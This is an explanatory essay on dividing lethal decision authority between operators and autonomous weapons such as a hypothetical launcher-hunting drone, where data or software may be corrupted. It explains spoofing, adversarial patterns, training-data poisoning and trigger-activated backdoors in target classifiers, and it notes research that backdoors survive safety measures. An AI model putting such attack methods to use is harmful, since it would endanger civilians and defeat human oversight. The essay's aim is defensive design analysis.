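# Dividing decisions between people and autonomous military systems when data or software may be corrupted

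## What decision authority is, and how data and software go wrong

Autonomous military systems are machines that carry out part of a military task without a person directing each step. Some drones navigate by themselves, some ship defences shoot down incoming missiles on their own, and some software ranks targets for a commander. They all rely on data (sensor readings, maps, records of what stands where) and on software that turns the data into an action, and both can be wrong. A record may be ten years out of date, a camera mount may slip, or an enemy may transmit false signals or hide code in a component. Armed forces therefore need to know who has the final say over what the system does. They need to know early because the answer affects what they design, buy and test. Much of the published policy on this is American.

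Decision authority is the right and the practical ability to start, approve, change or stop an action. An operator who has an abort button but only two seconds to press it has the right to stop the action but not the ability. Vignard warns in *The Weaponization of Increasingly Autonomous Technologies* (United Nations Institute for Disarmament Research, 2017) that designers can remove the human from a system by making it too fast for anyone to step in or too opaque for anyone to understand.

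### One drone, four stages

One example is a small armed drone whose job is to find and destroy missile launchers inside a set area. It has a satellite-navigation receiver, a camera, a target classifier and a radio link to an operator, who watches the camera picture and a map on a screen. The classifier is a program that takes a camera image and outputs a label with a confidence score, such as "missile launcher, 94%". Before take-off, the crew loads a mission file that holds the boundary of the area where the drone may attack, the known enemy sites, and the protected sites such as schools and hospitals.

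An older, widely used scale assigns a system one of ten levels of automation, from fully manual to fully automatic. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) instead divides the work into four classes of function: acquiring information, analysing it, selecting a decision or action, and implementing that action. Within one system, each function can have its own level of automation, anywhere from manual to automatic.

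| Stage | With a person in charge | With the machine in charge |
|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | The operator steers the drone and points the camera | The drone flies its own search pattern |
| Analysing it | The operator identifies the vehicle from the picture | The classifier labels the vehicle, and software works out its coordinates |
| Choosing an action | The operator orders the attack | The software orders the attack once the score passes a threshold |
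| Carrying it out | The operator flies the approach and releases the weapon | The autopilot does both |

With a human in the loop, the system acts only after a person approves the action. For example, a drone might handle every stage except the choice of action. It searches, labels and aims, then waits for the operator to press "approve". With a human on the loop, the software orders the attack while the operator watches and can call it off. The camera, classifier and screen are the same in both cases, but if the operator does nothing, whether from doubt, distraction or a dead radio, the drone attacks only when the human is on the loop.

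That difference matters under the US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). It defines an autonomous weapon as one that "once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator" (quoted in DefenseScoop, 2023), and expressly includes weapons that an operator supervises. The on-the-loop drone is therefore an autonomous weapon, but the in-the-loop drone is not. *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) describes a continuing dispute over what "autonomous weapons" means, and a presidential memorandum of June 2026 gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the policy, according to Formosa Deportiva's *El Pentágono ve un papel más amplio para la IA*.

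Practice may be moving from having a human in the loop to having a human monitor the system. The Pentagon revised its targeting doctrine in April 2026 but did not publish it. Bloomberg News reviewed the text, and its account, carried by NDTV as *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, reports that the doctrine treats having a human in the loop as current practice and foresees "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions.

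Keeping a person at the third stage is less of a safeguard than it seems if the first two have gone wrong. *AI Decision Support Systems*, a policy memo by Rosen and Anderson-Samways, makes this argument about software that recommends targets but never fires. The memo notes that Directive 3000.09 excludes such software on the presumption that it preserves human judgment. But by the time the commander chooses, the software has already determined which targets are on the list, their order and the estimates of civilian harm. The drone operator is in the same position, because choosing "Approve" means judging a label, a symbol on a map and a picture that other people or systems have produced.

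### Where the faults enter

The US Department of Defense lists accidents and attacks together as causes of failure. Human Rights Watch (2023) quotes the list as including human error and faulty interaction between people and machines. The 2012 version, reproduced by the Federation of American Scientists, ends with jamming, spoofing, decoys and battlefield surprises. The result to avoid is an "unintended engagement", the use of force against people or objects that the operators did not mean to target. Sorting the causes by where they enter the system helps in deciding who should have authority, because the entry point largely determines what the operator can see.

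Old or wrong records enter the system with the mission file. For example, the file might list a depot that has since become a school. Every component works, so the drone flies to the right coordinates and finds a building there, as its crew expected. The screen shows an enemy-site symbol on the school's roof.

Something similar seems to have happened in Iran. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war, a missile hit Shajareh Tayyebeh Elementary School in Minab, next to a Revolutionary Guard base. Iranian state media reported that at least 168 children and 14 teachers were killed, while Amnesty International reported 156 deaths, including 120 children. Satellite images from 2013 show the school and the base as one compound, but by 2016 a fence separated them and the school had its own entrance, according to Straight Arrow News' *US commanders ignored warnings before approving strike that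 hit Iranian school*. An analyst flagged the change in 2019, but in a system that wasn't connected to the authoritative target database.

Accounts differ on why nobody caught the error. Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery*, relaying the Washington Post, reports that Pentagon investigators found that staff relied heavily on Maven, Palantir's targeting system, and apparently expected it to identify outdated intelligence. Palantir responds that it was not responsible for the underlying data and that nothing shows a fault in its software. CNN's sources, cited by Straight Arrow News, say the targeting system warned that some records were out of date, but senior commanders approved strikes anyway for the sake of speed. Both accounts can be true, because a warning that a record is old does not show that the building is now a school. The Pentagon had published no findings by July,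 so these accounts rest on leaks, though *US may have struck Iranian girls' school after using outdated targeting data*, a Reuters story published in The Straits Times in March, cites two unnamed sources who also pointed to outdated data. People approved this strike, but the same record in the drone's mission file would have misdirected it too.

Sensor faults are the most ordinary failure. A dead camera is harmless because the operator sees the screen go black. A camera mount that has slipped by one degree is worse because the operator still sees a sharp picture with the crosshair on the launcher. At a range of 3 kilometres, the software places the launcher about 50 metres from its true position, and a weapon that flies to coordinates lands there.

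Jamming drowns a signal in noise and is usually easy to notice. If an enemy jams the satellite signal, the receiver loses its position and a warning appears on the screen. The drone then has to estimate its movement from speed and heading, and the error grows. If the enemy jams the radio link, the picture freezes and the operator loses any practical authority over the drone, which then follows its fallback, a preset action such as holding fire or flying home. An earlier version of the US Department of Defense's directive, since replaced, required that a semi-autonomous weapon on an unmanned platform not pick new targets when its link was lost or degraded. It could still attack targets that an authorised operator had already selected. Vignard adds that without communication, operators cannot tell whether the weapon is still working properly or whether somebody has tampered with it.

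Spoofing, in which the enemy sends false signals that the receiver accepts as real, is harder to notice. Let *p* be the drone's true position and *s* the shift that the false signals produce. The receiver outputs *p* + *s*, so the map draws the drone there and the boundary check tests whether *p* + *s* lies inside the permitted area. If the launcher lies at a distance and direction *d* from the drone, its computed coordinates are *p* + *s* + *d*. All three results are off by the same amount, so they agree with one another and no alarm sounds. The drone may then attack a vehicle two kilometres outside its permitted area while the map shows the drone well inside it. The operator can catch the error only if somebody notices that the roads in the camera picture do not match the roads on the map. That comparison is an independent check, meaning one that does not rely on the same data, code or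 assumptions as the thing it checks. A second boundary check is not independent, because it uses the same shifted position.

An opponent can also manipulate what the camera records. Vignard describes an attacker who alters the image of a stop sign so that a neural network classifies it as a different sign, ideally with changes too small for a person to notice. Similarly, a pattern on the roof of a bus might cause the drone's classifier to label it "launcher, 97%". The operator may still recognize the bus if the link carries enough detail. An inflatable launcher, however, could fool both the operator and the classifier.

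Engineers train the classifier on thousands of labelled pictures long before the flight. An enemy with access to the collection can poison this training data by altering some of it so that the trained model behaves wrongly. Suppose every picture of a launcher under a certain kind of netting is labelled "truck". The drone then flies over such launchers without reacting, and the operator sees no box or alert. Other false labels could make the model identify trucks as launchers. Rosen and Anderson-Samways describe the resulting behaviour as subtle and hard to find after the fact.

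Coding errors can cause harm without any action by an enemy. Suppose the routine that checks a target against a list of protected sites reads only the first thousand entries. If a hospital is entry 1,001, the drone would attack a target beside it while the screen showed "no protected site nearby", the same message it shows when the check works and no site is nearby. Every drone of that type would have the same error. Such errors can last a long time. Vignard cites the Heartbleed bug, which was in much of the world's computer software for nearly two and a half years before anyone discovered it, and an estimate that such flaws remain for ten months on average before they are repaired.

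A backdoor is hidden behaviour, in code or in a model, that appears only on a chosen trigger. A drone with a backdoor could pass its trials and fly normally for a year, until its camera picks up a particular marking and the classifier labels friendly vehicles as enemy launchers, with the usual bounding box and high confidence score. Attackers have opportunities to plant backdoors through suppliers. *Assured Autonomy* (Topcu, Bliss and colleagues, 2020) points out that developers of autonomous systems depend on a deep supply chain and on open-source software that they do not control, and that their products inherit the weaknesses of these parts. Rosen and Anderson-Samways report that research on AI models suggests backdoors can survive standard safety measures, including deliberate attempts to trigger the hidden behaviour, though this evidence comes from experiments and not from combat.

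A compromised update can introduce any of the software faults above into a drone that passed every earlier test. The drone's behavior may then change from one day to the next, while the screen correctly shows that its software is up to date.

It is much clearer that any of this could happen to fielded weapons than how often it does. Vignard recalls that Michael Gilmore, then the Pentagon's director of operational testing, concluded from a 2014 review that nearly all the US weapon systems tested had significant cyber vulnerabilities. That finding is old, and it doesn't show how often attackers exploited those vulnerabilities.

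### Errors by chance and errors by design

An unreliable system makes errors at random, so an error is as likely where it is harmless as where it is terrible. An opponent who corrupts the system places the errors where they do the most harm. Test reports usually give a single average for accuracy, which can look excellent even when the system has been corrupted in this way.

Suppose the drone's classifier labels 1,000 vehicles, 10 of which are ambulances and school buses, with 98% accuracy. If its 20 errors fall at random, the expected number among the 10 protected vehicles is 10 × 0.02, or 0.2. Now suppose an opponent poisons the training data so that the classifier labels all 10 protected vehicles as launchers and the other 990 vehicles correctly. Accuracy rises to 99%, but the expected number of errors on protected vehicles rises from 0.2 to 10.

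More generally, let *e* be the chance of an error in a given situation and *c* the cost of an error there. The expected harm is the average of *e* × *c*, and

average(*e* × *c*) = average(*e*) × average(*c*) + covariance(*e*, *c*).

The covariance measures how much more likely errors are in cases where they would do more harm. When errors occur at random, it is zero, and the expected harm can be calculated from the average accuracy and a reasonable estimate of the average harm an error would do. An opponent tries to increase the covariance by causing errors where they would do the most harm, and an accuracy test does not measure it.

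The averages are also limited because they cover only the situations the testers chose. A backdoor whose trigger never appeared in testing adds nothing to the measured error, but the opponent decides how often the trigger appears in war. Topcu and colleagues state more generally that assurance, the argument that a system is safe to use, holds only in the system's intended context, including the faults and threats its makers assumed.

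Repeating a check also stops helping when the same corruption affects both checks. Two drones with the same poisoned classifier, or two receivers under the same false signal, make the same mistake. A second look is an easy and effective guard against random error, because two independent looks that are each wrong 2% of the time are both wrong in only 0.04% of cases.

The two kinds of error are not fully distinct. Fog spoils a whole afternoon's pictures at once, and errors can pile up in the worst places with no enemy involved. *US officers ignored intelligence alerts before fatal school strike in Iran* (Aydogan, 2026), citing CNN's reporting, says that before the strikes analysts updated the records of mobile and higher-threat targets first and left fixed sites for later. This was a sensible way to ration time, but it left the oldest data on fixed sites, which can have schools next door.

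### Who decides on a shared bad input

In most of these cases the operator's screen looks normal because it relies on the same data and software as the machine. The map uses the same receiver as the drone's boundary check, and the label on the picture comes from the classifier that may be wrong. People also tend to accept a machine's output despite signs that it is wrong (automation bias), and a machine has limited ability to detect that its own inputs or code are corrupt. This leaves open who should decide when the operator and the machine may both be relying on the same bad input.

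One view of decision authority is that a person must make the final decision on every use of force, because only a person can question whether the whole picture is wrong and be held responsible for the result. Another is that people should set limits beforehand on place, time and type of target, and let the machine act within them. Authority could also shift between the operator and the machine during the mission, depending on which one current evidence shows to be more reliable. A fourth view is that nobody should have this authority if a force cannot show that its system is reliable under attack, because the force should not field such a system. Supporters of a binding treaty on autonomous weapons also want legal restrictions. After the 2023 directive came out, Harvard Law School's International Human Rights Clinic noted that the United States, Russia, China and others investing in such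 weapons had consistently resisted these restrictions.

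## The view that a person must keep the final decision

Supporters of this view want a person to approve each attack, though they admit that people make terrible mistakes in war. They argue that people make different mistakes from machines, know things that the data feed doesn't contain, and can be held responsible for the result.

A mission over Serbia illustrates this view. On 17 April 1999, two American F-15E jets set out to destroy a mobile radar, using coordinates from an air operations centre. One crew launched a weapon with an infrared camera in its nose and steered it by the picture. Twelve seconds before impact the picture sharpened, and the crew saw what looked like a church steeple. With three seconds left, the weapons officer steered the weapon into an empty field. The tape later showed a Serbian Orthodox church and nothing that anyone could positively identify as a radar. Scharre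 (2016), in *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, takes the story from an article in favour of crewed fighters, so it was chosen to persuade. It still matches the case of the drone with the out-of-date mission file. A bomb guided only by the coordinates would have hit whatever stood there, but this crew had a picture that did not depend on them.

Scharre, who wrote the report for the Center for a New American Security, a US think tank, says the crew did three jobs. They guided the weapon, judged whether the target was worth the harm, and stood ready to stop the attack if something was wrong. He expects machines to take over the guiding in many cases, often with better accuracy, but thinks the other two jobs may be far harder to automate.

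His report deals only with safety. Defense One's *Keeping Killer Robots on a Tight Leash* addresses responsibility. A soldier who uses an autonomous weapon is responsible for switching it on, while the engineers and programmers who designed it are responsible for which targets it selects. A state could write rules that assign blame afterwards, but decisions about the use of force would still pass from military professionals, who are supposed to be expert in them, to people outside the profession.

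### What Stanislav Petrov knew

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was in charge of the bunker near Moscow that checked warnings from Soviet early-warning satellites. The computer reported a missile launch from the United States, then four more. It rated the reliability of the alert as "highest", according to the BBC's *Stanislav Petrov* (2013). Petrov correctly decided in less than five minutes that the alarm was false, and told his superiors so.

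Petrov had some specific information as well as the gut feeling he spoke of, though people often attribute his decision to instinct. He described this information in The Washington Post's *I Had A Funny Feeling In My Gut* (1999). He had heard many times that an American attack would be massive, and five missiles could do little damage. He had worked with the satellite system since its beginnings in the 1970s and knew that it was "raw" and that the authorities had rushed it into service. The ground radars, which a different command centre controlled, showed no missiles.

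According to the BBC interview, the alert also looked too good to him. A target had to pass 28 or 29 checks, and he was not sure that a real one could pass them all under those conditions. In this version, "satellite radar operators" told him they had registered nothing, but the protocol required the decision to rest on the computer readouts.

These items were not equally useful, and a little probability shows why. After the display reports five missiles,

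odds of an attack = earlier odds × P(five reported | attack) / P(five reported | no attack).

The computer could assess how closely a signal resembled a launch. Petrov's training helped him judge the top of the fraction, the chance of such a report during a real attack. If an attack would involve hundreds of missiles, a report of only five would be very unlikely. His experience of the system helped him judge the bottom, the chance of the same report without an attack, because an immature system could easily report missiles that did not exist. The radars added little evidence, because they can't see beyond the horizon and would have picked up real missiles only some minutes after the satellites did. At that moment they would probably have shown nothing whether or not missiles had been launched.

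The likely cause of the alarm was sunlight. Forden, Podvig and Postol (2000) calculated in *False alarm, nuclear danger* that the satellite, the main US missile field in Montana and the sun lined up just as the alarm sounded. High clouds could then have reflected sunlight into the infrared sensors, producing a flash that resembled a missile's exhaust. The software that should have filtered out such reflections failed to do so, although no enemy had tampered with the system. Every launch report came from the same satellite.

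Petrov was responsible only for validating the warning, so the popular story that he prevented a nuclear war overstates his authority. Korducki (2025), in *The Man Who Helped Avert Nuclear Armageddon*, quotes Pavel Podvig, a researcher at the UN Institute for Disarmament Research, as saying that "nobody would've pressed the button". Petrov was several layers down the chain of command and could neither order a launch nor stop one. The alert had also reached the general staff automatically before he judged it.

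Petrov was also unsure. He later put the odds at 50-50, and he believed that his colleagues, professional soldiers who had learned to obey orders, would have raised the alarm. The case shows that a person can know something relevant that a machine does not. It is poor evidence of how often people use such knowledge, because the case became famous for a guess that turned out well. Petrov's rule about five missiles could also have failed. Scharre describes how a single Norwegian research rocket alarmed Russia in 1995. One missile made no sense as a first strike, but it could have been a high-altitude nuclear burst meant to blind Russian satellites before a larger attack.

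Petrov's case supports the responsibility argument less than one might expect. He told the BBC that if he had passed the warning on, "nobody would have said a word against it". After he rejected it, investigators questioned him hard, and he received a reprimand for mistakes in the logbook. An officer who expects blame only for contradicting the computer has a good reason to agree with it. Personal responsibility improves decisions only if the force also holds people accountable for approving a false alarm.

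### One flaw across a whole fleet

Scharre makes an argument about safety that does not depend on exceptional officers. He assumes that an autonomous weapon works properly and lawfully most of the time, and asks how much harm it could do when it fails. He calls this its damage potential. It depends on the weapon's power, rate of attack, ammunition and range, and on how long a person takes to notice and correct the failure. For a fleet, damage potential includes the harm that every weapon of that type in operation could do, because identical weapons are likely to share the same software flaw or the same vulnerability to hacking.

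He compares four weapons that hunt enemy radars. Suppose they all use the same seeker, and it starts to mistake friendly or civilian objects for radars.

- The HARM missile flies for about four and a half minutes towards a radar that the crew has already picked out. It can make one mistake, within a small area, and the crew can then stop firing.
- The Harpy, a munition that circles until it finds a radar and then crashes into it, can search for more than two and a half hours. It can also make only one mistake, but has far more chances to make it.
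- A hypothetical drone that asks a person to approve each target might search just as widely. Each attack needs a new approval, so the operator can stop after the first bad one.
- A hypothetical drone that needs no approval could stay up for 8 to 24 hours and keep attacking the wrong objects until it ran out of missiles.

The seeker makes the same error in all four weapons, so the difference in harm comes from how far each can go before a person decides again. Scharre compares the person to the circuit breakers that halt trading on a stock exchange when prices plunge. He does not claim that the person will prevent the first wrong attack. People were in the loop when US Patriot batteries shot down friendly aircraft in 2003, and he counts their ability to halt the system afterwards in their favour.

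Even a very reliable weapon needs this protection if it meets enough friendly units. If it has a 1 in 10,000 chance of attacking each one, two million encounters would lead to about 200 attacks. People err too, perhaps more often, but Scharre considers it extremely unlikely that thousands of them would make precisely the same mistake.

A simple calculation shows how much this variety could be worth, and where it stops helping. Take 40 drones with two missiles each and a poisoned classifier that labels buses as launchers. With nobody approving targets, they could make 80 wrong attacks. Now suppose that operators review the false targets one at a time, that each accepts a false target with probability *a*, independently of the others, and that the first refusal grounds the whole fleet. The expected number of wrong attacks is then

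*a* + *a*² + … + *a*⁸⁰.

If *a* is 0.9, this is about 9, so operators who approve nine in ten false targets would still prevent most of the harm. If *a* is 0.99, the figure is about 55. If the display is so convincing that every operator accepts it, the figure returns to 80.

This argument depends on operators acting independently, and operators who share one corrupted display are not independent. For Scharre's circuit breaker to work, a refusal also has to reach the other operators, and someone has to inspect the wreckage after the first attack to find out whether the system hit the wrong target, such as a bus.

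Scharre does not rule out every weapon that fires without human approval. At least 30 countries had defensive systems that could do this when he wrote, because incoming rockets and missiles can leave too little time for a person to approve. These systems protect crewed ships, bases and vehicles, and they target objects rather than people. He sets a high bar of military necessity for other autonomous weapons, and he sees little case for ones that attack people.

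### Why a software switch is not enough

An attacker who takes over a drone's software could make it start the wrong attacks and also prevent anyone from switching it off. For this reason, Scharre prefers weapons that people can disable by hand. On a ship or a base, the controls are wired and the crew can physically shut the weapon down, but a remote operator has to send a command over a radio link to the software that may be at fault. Defense One makes the same point about software "kill switches", which work only if the link holds and the system still responds to commands.

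A hand-operated breaker is an independent check, but nobody can reach one on a drone in flight. The nearest equivalent might be a timer, separate from the main computer, that cuts power to the weapon release after 40 minutes. A second radio receiver wired straight to the release circuit would let the operator cut the power sooner, although an enemy could jam that receiver too.

Someone also has to decide in advance what the drone does when the link fails. Scharre sets out three possibilities. A "fail-safe" drone attacks only targets that a person has already authorised. A "fail-dangerous" one may also use limited force to defend itself, and a "fail-deadly" one may choose new targets. Only the first leaves every decision to use force to a person, but it also lets an enemy stop the drone from attacking new targets by jamming the radio.

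Scharre thinks it would be strange to cut the operator's link to the system on purpose to keep hackers out. Malicious code can still get in during maintenance, for example on a USB stick, and the operator would then have no chance of regaining control.

### What the view asks of a design

A person has real authority over a decision only if designers build that authority into the system. In *Preserving Decision Sovereignty in Military AI*, Wei and Shu (2026) list four properties that a system needs for this purpose. They are mainly concerned that commercial suppliers could gain influence over military decisions, and their paper is conceptual, with no tests of the design. The properties are still useful when data is corrupted, but each needs some adjustment if the system itself might be giving the operator false information.

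Contestability means that authorised people can reject or override an output without breaking the workflow. On the drone, "reject" should take no more effort than "approve", and the drone should continue searching after a rejection. If a rejection ends the mission, or the same bus reappears ten seconds later as a new target, operators will learn to stop rejecting. Operators should also be able to reject the information used to identify and locate targets. If they see that the roads in the picture do not match the map, they need a way to mark the drone's position as unreliable, which should block every attack that depends on it.

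Traceability helps an operator make better use of that right by showing which model, version, data and rules shaped an output. The enemy-site symbol on the school roof would carry the dates of the record and of the last check. The screen would also show that the classifier changed yesterday and that the protected-site check read 1,000 of 1,400 entries. This would help with old records, the coding error and perhaps a suspicious update. It would help much less with poisoned training data, because the operator would see the correct name of a model that someone had corrupted months before. Compromised software could also write a false trace, so a separate component should keep the trace.

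Ambiguous or high-consequence cases should go automatically to a more senior person. A low confidence score is a bad trigger when data is corrupted, because the system can be wrong and still report high confidence. The poisoned classifier labels the bus with very high confidence, and Petrov's computer gave its false alarm the top rating. Better triggers would be a school within 200 metres, a record more than a year old, or a disagreement between satellite navigation and the position that the drone estimates from its own speed and heading. The senior officer also needs new information, since reviewing the same picture again would only delay the decision.

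The last property, non-self-execution, means that a model's output cannot directly trigger an attack. The classifier may produce a label and coordinates, but the weapon stays locked until a signal arrives from the operator's station. If the same computer runs the classifier and checks for approval, a backdoor could forge the approval, so the lock should be in separate hardware. This property excludes the on-the-loop version of the drone.

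### An operator who sees only the screen

A drone could have all four properties and still leave its operator pressing "approve" every few seconds. Firlej and Taeihagh (2020), in *Regulating human control over autonomous systems*, quote a US delegation to international talks on autonomous weapons, which said that an operator "only reflexively pressing a button" would exercise little or no judgment. The delegation was defending the US standard of "appropriate levels of human judgment", which does not always require a person to approve each attack. Its objection is still valid, because an operator who is under time pressure and knows only what the system displays is just formally approving the machine's decision.

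American officers faced a similar false alarm three years before Petrov did. On 3 June 1980, a display at Strategic Air Command, which ran the US bomber force, showed two missiles launched from submarines and, 18 seconds later, 200. A faulty 47-cent chip was inserting the digit 2 into messages from NORAD, the main warning centre. The officers also had direct data from satellites and radars, which showed no attack. About two minutes after the first false reading, they sent the bomber crews to their aircraft to start the engines. NORAD gave the all-clear a minute later, but the incident lasted 33 minutes. During that time, other officers called a higher-level conference and an airborne command post took off in the Pacific. The fault returned three days later, and the crews started their engines again.

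*Nuclear weapons, AI, and the June 1980 US false alarms* (2023), a post on Podvig's Russian Nuclear Forces site, concludes that having a human in the loop "does not really guarantee anything". That is fair, but the episode can also be read more favourably. Starting engines was reversible, the command posts became convinced that the data were false, and nobody launched anything. People did catch the error, though slowly and after some risky steps. The post suggests that they lacked a checklist item for saying that they did not trust the display.

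Defenders of human authority can accept most of this objection. They can reply that the fault lies in how the operator's job is designed, and that operators need independent information and fewer decisions. The Soviet Union seems to have acted on the need for independent information. According to Forden and colleagues, the year after Petrov's alarm it apparently began using another satellite to view the American missile fields from a very different angle, so that sunlight could not dazzle both satellites at once. For the drone, the second source could be a recent satellite photograph from outside the mission system, or a soldier who can see the road.

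If one operator handles 12 drones and each proposes a target every six minutes, the operator has 30 seconds per decision. With three drones, the operator has two minutes, which might be enough to compare the roads with a separate map, but the force needs four times as many operators. It also needs a link that can carry a usable picture. Scharre thinks the drone could send an image of the target and its surroundings at fairly low bandwidth, perhaps to a person in a nearby vehicle, although that puts the person closer to the enemy.

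The 1980 alarms suggest that even independent information may not be enough, because those officers had it and still acted on the false display. But an operator trained to watch for deception may also reject real targets. If Petrov had been wrong to dismiss the warning he saw, the first warheads would have landed minutes later.

Much of this dispute is factual. A force can measure how often operators with a separate source and two minutes to think catch a false target, how often they reject a true one, and whether they all miss the same false targets. Experiments have begun to address some of these questions. But no experiment can settle whether a person ought to answer for each killing even where a machine would make fewer mistakes, or how much military advantage a country should give up to ensure that a person does. Somebody who believes a person ought to answer for each killing could accept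 every finding against human operators and still want one to decide. If measurements show that human approval does not reduce wrongful deaths, those who support it only for that reason ought to change their position.

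## The view that people should set limits beforehand and let the machine decide within them

Supporters want people to make the important decisions before the mission starts. A commander sets which kinds of target the system may attack, in which area, for how long and under what rules. The machine then picks individual targets within those limits without further approval. Supporters distrust last-moment approval because the person giving it may have only a few seconds, no working radio link, and a screen showing only information the machine already has.

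Supporters of this view can point to 14 April 1994, when American F-15 pilots shot down two US Army Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq and killed all 26 people aboard. The pilots had mistaken the helicopters for Iraqi Hinds. Someone on the radar aircraft overhead had cleared the Black Hawks to enter the area, but the controller talking to the pilots didn't know that. One investigation found 130 human errors behind the accident, according to Technology and Society's *Lethal Autonomous Weapons* (2019). Its author, a robotics professor who once flew fighters for the US Navy, thinks people who must decide under such pressure do not have meaningful control.

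### Half a minute to stop a missile

Time pressure is worst for a crew defending itself. If a missile flies towards a ship at 680 metres a second, about twice the speed of sound, and the ship's radar detects it at 20 kilometres, it will arrive in 20,000 / 680, or about 29 seconds. The crew can't use all of that time, because the radar needs, say, 5 seconds to establish a track, the software needs 3 seconds to identify it and the launcher needs 2 seconds to fire. Suppose also that the interceptor averages 1,000 metres a second and has to hit the missile at least 2 kilometres from the ship. Real systems will differ from these round, illustrative figures.

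| Seconds | One shot only | Keeping time for a second shot |
|---|---|---|
| From detection to the latest useful first interception | 26.5 | 19.5 |
| Interceptor's flight | −2.0 | −6.8 |
| Launch | −2.0 | −2.0 |
| Tracking and identification | −8.0 | −8.0 |
| Left for a person | 14.5 (rounded) | 2.7 |

The last column assumes the crew wants time to fire again if the first interceptor misses, and needs 3 seconds to see whether it did. The first interception then has to happen earlier and farther out, so the interceptor also has to fly for longer. Technology and Society puts the delay between seeing a problem and acting on it at about half a second, even for someone paying full attention. That leaves roughly two seconds to decide whether the track is real. If the radar detects the missile at 12 kilometres, the person has 2.7 seconds even with a single shot, and a second shot is impossible.

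People can still decide in advance when to switch the system on and what counts as a threat. In *Bounded Autonomy*, Schraagen describes this approach in naval close-in weapons such as Phalanx and Goalkeeper, which date from the 1970s. Operators set minimum and maximum values for an object's speed and angle of approach, and the activated weapon engages any object within those limits. Crews use these weapons only as a last resort, partly because they will also destroy a friendly target that falls within the limits.

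The argument from speed is much weaker for the drone that hunts missile launchers. A parked launcher may stay where it is for many minutes. Waiting is risky because the launcher could fire or drive away while the operator looks at the picture, but the operator usually has more than two seconds. For that drone, the case for preset limits depends more on whether people decide better in advance and on what happens when the radio fails.

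### Deciding at a desk

Technology and Society proposes "meaningful human certification" in place of human control at the moment of attack. A senior person would certify that a target is legitimate and specify the conditions under which it stays legitimate. Manufacturers and armed forces would separately have to prove through rigorous tests that the weapon identifies and attacks such targets better than people would in similar circumstances, and that it is strongly protected against hacking. The proposal would also end the American policy of indemnifying weapons manufacturers against battlefield accidents.

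Under this standard, the author would accept a Tomahawk cruise missile for use against bridges and other fixed, well-mapped targets, but not weapons that rely on machine learning to find moving or newly discovered targets. The author made that judgement in 2019, and image recognition has improved a great deal since. But the standard requires a comparison with people in battlefield conditions, so a high score on ordinary pictures would not meet it.

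Certifying the target is less of a safeguard when records are wrong. The author says that weapons like the Tomahawk make mistakes only when a person picks the wrong target or enters the wrong information, but an out-of-date record leads people to do just that. NATO's 1999 bombing of the Chinese embassy in Belgrade was a planned attack on a fixed target, and the review before the strike missed the error.

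Michael Santoro, a management professor, argues in an essay for the Modern War Institute at West Point that the military should decide in advance which errors it would rather risk. In his example, intelligence links a white van to a threat, and soldiers who see a white van must judge from its movements and timing whether it is the right one. Santoro argues that if such cues are regular enough to guide a soldier, engineers can build them into a model, and if they are not, a tired and frightened soldier's intuition is a poor basis for killing someone. A soldier or a model will sometimes miss a real threat and sometimes attack a harmless van, and guarding more strictly against one error means accepting more of the other.

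A short calculation shows what settling this in advance could involve. Let *p* be the probability that the van is a threat, *M* the harm from letting a real threat pass and *F* the harm from attacking an innocent van. Attacking causes less expected harm than waiting when

*p* × *M* > (1 − *p*) × *F*, or equivalently *p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*).

If leaders judge that attacking an innocent van is 19 times as bad as missing a threat, the machine should attack only when the probability that a van is a threat exceeds 95%. A machine can apply that threshold to the thousandth van exactly as it did to the first, which a platoon of soldiers probably can't.

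But the machine applies the threshold to its confidence score, which may be far from *p*. *Meaningful Human Command* (Devitt, 2023) gives the example of a classifier that reports an enemy truck with 95% confidence when only a set of cardboard wheels is in front of it. The score measures how well the picture fits what the model learned. The drone could therefore attack the cardboard, or the bus with a pattern on its roof, even if leaders chose a sensible threshold.

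Santoro asks why one operator under great pressure should cope with a strange situation that a model trained on extensive data can't. When data is corrupted, one good reason is that the operator sometimes has information that the machine doesn't, as the F-15E crew over Serbia did. Santoro limits his claim to operators with "no more information than the system itself possesses", so he disagrees less with the defenders of human approval than his tone suggests. He also keeps people on watch for signs that the whole system is failing, such as attacks that drift away from the expected pattern. This could stop a poisoned classifier after it had attacked several buses, but it would do little to protect the first one.

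Schraagen calls machine freedom within human limits "bounded autonomy". He separates the mission (what the system should do and under which constraints) from the platform's ability to select and engage targets by itself. People are responsible for the mission, and hundreds of them often work on it for months. NATO's definition of autonomy similarly describes a system functioning "within parameters established by programming". Schraagen thinks commanders would reject a weapon that could rewrite its own rules, because nobody could predict its behaviour. The same reasoning applies to a weapon whose rules somebody else can rewrite. At a minimum, nobody should be able to change the drone's software between approval of the limits and the end of the flight.

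Soldiers already work within limits of this sort. In mission command, which NATO and many Western armies profess to follow, a commander explains the purpose, sets the constraints and the acceptable risk, and lets subordinates work out the rest. *Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) proposes extending this approach to machines, though it rates several of the approach's principles as only partly applicable to them. If an order to strike a supposed depot rests on bad information, a lieutenant who arrives and sees children in the yard understands that the order no longer makes sense, but a drone compares the target's coordinates and label with its limits, and both may pass.

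### An order for a machine

Devitt, a philosopher and cognitive scientist, suggests writing the limits into an "advance control directive". The model is the medical directive in which patients state which treatments they would refuse if they later became unable to decide. Devitt lists nine kinds of content. They include the system's weaknesses, the missions it may carry out, the commander's attitude to risk, who is responsible for which function, and the records it must keep. A directive for the drone might contain the following, with numbers invented for illustration:

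- Attack only missile launchers, inside a marked square of 10 by 10 kilometres, between 14:00 and 14:40.
- Make no more than two attacks.
- Do not attack within 300 metres of a listed school or hospital, or at all if the list is more than a week old.
- Do not attack if the satellite position differs by more than 200 metres from the position that the drone estimates from speed and heading.
- If the link fails for more than a minute, select no new targets and fly home.
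- Record the picture, position and software version for every attack.

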